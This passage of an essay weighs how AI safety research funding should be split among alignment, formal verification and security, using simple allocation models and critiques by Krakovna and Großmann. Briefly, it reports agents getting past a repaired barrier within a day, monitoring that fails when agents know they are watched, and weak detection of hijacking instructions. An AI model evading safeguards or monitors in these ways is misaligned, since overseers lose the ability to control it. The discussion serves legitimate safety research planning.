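Some researchers hold that alignment deserves priority because neither formal verification nor security measures can correct a wrong goal. Security measures also face a harder test every year as models get better at finding flaws. Juric and colleagues ranked alignment first in the long run because a system that shares human goals does not need such measures.

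The 2026 incidents partly support this, since OpenAI's agents got past one repaired barrier within a day. But some of the incidents were accidents that better goals alone might not have prevented. Anthropic had told its models that they were attacking a simulation, and even a model with excellent values could do real damage before it noticed that this was false.

Even if alignment matters most, it doesn't follow that it should get nearly all the research effort. If alignment had three times the weight of each of the other two fields, its best share under logarithmic returns would be 60%. To justify more than 90%, it would need more than 18 times the weight of each. Some people who prioritize alignment may accept that figure, especially for systems far more capable than people, where any barrier looks temporary, but it is hard to defend for the agents that companies run today.

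### The case for putting verification or security first

Others take the opposite view because nobody can yet confirm that a model is aligned, whereas engineers can test a sandbox and anyone can rerun a proof checker.

Whether alignment progress can be confirmed matters more if developers wait for evidence of safety before releasing a model. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and alignment research lowers it to 2% in a way that nobody can demonstrate. If a company would have released the model anyway, the release is now safer. If the company is waiting for evidence that the risk is below 3%, it keeps waiting. Unconfirmed progress is therefore worth most where developers would release regardless, and work that produces evidence is worth most where they, or a regulator, would otherwise hold the model back. Competition probably keeps the leading companies closer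 to the first case, which is an uncomfortable argument for alignment research.

Security is also harder to confirm than it looks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects recent results showing that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know that someone is watching. Detectors for hijacking instructions do little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context an agent sees.

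Verification is limited by the range of problems it can cover. In the discussion beneath *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a sceptical reader asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a gatekeeper would need to stop an AI system from manipulating people. The reader also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems were kept to tasks with checkable solutions. The second question seems the right one. If the fraction is large, companies might accept the restriction, and verification could provide much of the safety needed. If it's small, they will run unverified agents for everything else, and proofs will protect only the systems around those agents.

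### The argument for a portfolio

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, so different teams should work under different assumptions. If future systems resemble today's, researchers can learn most from experiments on current models. If they don't, theory and alternative designs matter more. Krakovna also distinguished between writing a requirement down and learning it from data, and between a unified system and one made of separate parts that check one another. A line of research is justified by covering a reasonable assumption that others have left out.

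Krakovna was writing about long-term safety research in general and didn't compare the three kinds. The argument still applies fairly well, because verification relies on explicit requirements and separable parts, while human feedback relies on learning from data. Krakovna listed modular systems among the neglected assumptions. Krakovna's example, the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, didn't turn out well, and the institute later moved away from it. That doesn't refute the argument, since anyone who backs many long shots expects most of them to fail.

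A stronger objection is that the portfolio argument can justify nearly any allocation. Investors diversify because they dislike risk, but a donor trying to prevent accidents should care about the expected number prevented, and would put everything into the best option if returns never diminished. The case for spreading money therefore has to rest on diminishing returns or on how barriers combine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw the same conclusion for layers of defence. Spreading is best for a large budget, which exhausts the easy gains in one layer, but a small budget may be better spent on a single layer.

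Probabilities can supply the weights that the argument also needs. Suppose that only one of the three kinds will matter, that *p*ᵢ is the chance that it is kind *i*, and that returns are logarithmic. The expected good is then the sum of *p*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ, which is greatest when each share *x*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is what matters, 30% for security and 10% for verification should want a 60–30–10 split. In a comparison of only iterative alignment and guaranteed safe AI, present staffing would be best if the latter had a 2% to 17% chance of being the one that matters. The upper figure seems defensible, but the lower one requires a lot of confidence that guaranteed safe AI will not matter, given that experts in the 2025 survey split between the highest and lowest marks on whether verifiable designs could work.

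Funders usually diversify within alignment instead of across the three kinds of research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that overinvesting in interpretability could leave AI systems less safe if it took money from safeguards that work sooner. It recommends estimating the marginal gain in safety before any large investment. It also recommends spreading money over interpretability, evaluations, training methods, monitoring, the software around a model, and technical governance, but doesn't include formal verification.

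### Whether alignment is solvable, or enough

Großmann rejects the idea that alignment is a problem someone could solve once, and makes three connected claims.

Großmann's first objection is that alignment has no well-defined target. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them, for example by making people more accepting of machines that act independently. Großmann also objects to calling a system misaligned because things turned out badly. If an AI system had invented today's language-model architecture in 2000, as its users wished, later harm from language models wouldn't show that the system that invented it had been misaligned.

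The second claim is that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet even a fixed target in an open-ended world. Besides the NP-completeness of verifying neural networks, Großmann cites a proof that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable for sufficiently general programs, so no procedure can answer correctly in every case. Training also relies on imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and rare failures add up when millions of people use a system.

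The third claim is that aligned systems can still do harm together. Großmann cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents, built from models trained on Anthropic's written principles, met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. An older example is software that directs police patrols. More patrols in an area lead to more recorded crime there, which leads the software to send more patrols, and this loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Nobody intends this, so it fits the definition of an accident. The program may meet its specification, no intruder is involved, and the program does what its users asked.

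The second claim is the weakest guide to spending. Großmann accepts that the impossibility results concern worst cases and that narrow problems may be solvable. For example, no procedure can verify every possible program, but engineers proved seL4 correct by writing it so that a proof was feasible. More importantly, an unsolvable problem can still be worth more effort, and the allocation model doesn't assume that any problem will be fully solved. If a model answers a billion requests a day and fails once in a million, it fails 1,000 times a day. Reducing the rate tenfold would prevent 900 of those failures, even though the problem would remain unsolved.

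Taken at face value, the second claim would also count against all three kinds of research. The hardness results apply to proofs about networks at least as much as to alignment, and Großmann's evidence on monitoring counts against a form of security engineering. Großmann also raises the usual objection to guaranteed safe AI, that its world model may be wrong.

The first claim is weaker for severe accidents than for everyday ones. People disagree about what an AI system should say on abortion, but hardly anyone wants an agent to hack a health service. Großmann anticipates this objection, arguing that it assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, which is difficult in a complex society. That is a fair answer for slow, indirect harms but a less convincing one for an agent breaking into a server.

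Only the third claim has real consequences for funding, because it concerns accidents that none of the three kinds of research is designed to prevent. Großmann wants money spent on reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient before alignment is solved. That would mean a fourth share of funding, for work such as the British Systemic Safety Grants, which offered up to £4 million compared with the Alignment Project's £27 million. Großmann admits that none of the experiments on groups of agents established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they can't show how much of the problem would remain if the agents were better aligned.

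### Counting the neighbouring fields

Verification looks neglected if one counts only the 10 to 100 people working on guaranteed safe AI, but much less so if one counts everyone who works on formal methods. AI security likewise looks much less neglected if one includes the commercial security industry.

The sensible answer is to count neighbouring work by how much of it carries over. If *d* people work directly on a problem, *A* work in the wider field, and a fraction *s* of what the latter do is useful for the problem, the effective effort is

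$$x = d + sA$$

With 50 direct workers and an illustrative wider field of 5,000, the effective effort is 100 workers if 1% of the wider work carries over. One more person is then worth half as much as if only direct workers counted. If 20% carries over, the effective effort is 1,050 workers, and one more person is worth 1/21 as much as if only direct workers counted.

The fraction of existing knowledge that carries over to AI safety varies more within each kind of research than between them. Nearly everything engineers have learned about verifying operating systems applies to a sandbox for AI agents, so verifying sandboxes is less neglected than it seems, but it is also more tractable because the tools and experts already exist. Very little carries over to proofs about the behaviour of a large language model. In security, much more carries over to protecting passwords and networks than to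 confining a company's own agents.

Anyone who includes the security industry when judging how crowded AI security is should also include the product teams who train chatbots to be helpful when judging alignment. Alignment is then easily the most crowded of the three fields. Including neighbouring work for one field but not another makes it easy to reach whatever answer one prefers.

If AI safety lacks skilled people more than money, as the experts polled in February 2026 thought, funders can also put money to use faster in kinds of research that can recruit from a neighbouring field with thousands of trained people. This is partly why ARIA could set up eight verified-software projects within months of its call. Alignment has no comparable pool of trained people outside the AI companies, which pay far more than charities can.

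### When AI does the checkable work

AI systems are becoming very good at work that a machine can check, such as writing proofs or finding exploits. Claims about a model's goals can't be checked this way, so developers can't simply run thousands of AI researchers on alignment and keep the answers that pass. This difference was part of ARIA's reason for changing course, and it seems to favour spending less on proofs, which will soon be easy to produce, and more on alignment.

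The mathematics gives a less obvious answer. Suppose AI makes each unit of effort in verification *k* times as productive. With logarithmic returns, its contribution becomes

$$w \ln(kx) = w \ln k + w \ln x$$

The first term doesn't depend on *x*, so the best split stays the same even though verification gets more done with its share. The best split does change if returns diminish more slowly, as they may in a young field. With square-root returns, the best share is proportional to *w*²*k*.

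The size of *k* depends on the parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose writing proofs makes up 80% of a project's cost, and choosing the requirement and checking the assumptions make up the other 20%. If AI makes proofs 100 times cheaper, the project still costs 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 20.8% of what it did, so *k* is about 4.8. Project Glasswing ran into a similar limit when finding flaws became cheap but fixing them did not. With equal weights, verification's best share would remain a third under logarithmic returns and rise to about 70% under square-root returns. That range is too wide to plan a budget by, but cheaper proof doesn't justify a smaller share in either case. The argument for a smaller share has to be ARIA's, that the companies will pay for the proof-writing tools anyway, and it applies only to those tools, not to the requirements.

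As AI systems take over more of the research, computing power will replace staff as the main resource to divide. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models. The answer depends on how valuable it is to finish a more capable model sooner. The paper also finds that when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, adding more helps relatively little, and slowing research on more capable models helps by giving that progress more time. Work that depends on human judgement fits that description. For example, verification teams and alignment researchers both need people to decide what a specification should require.
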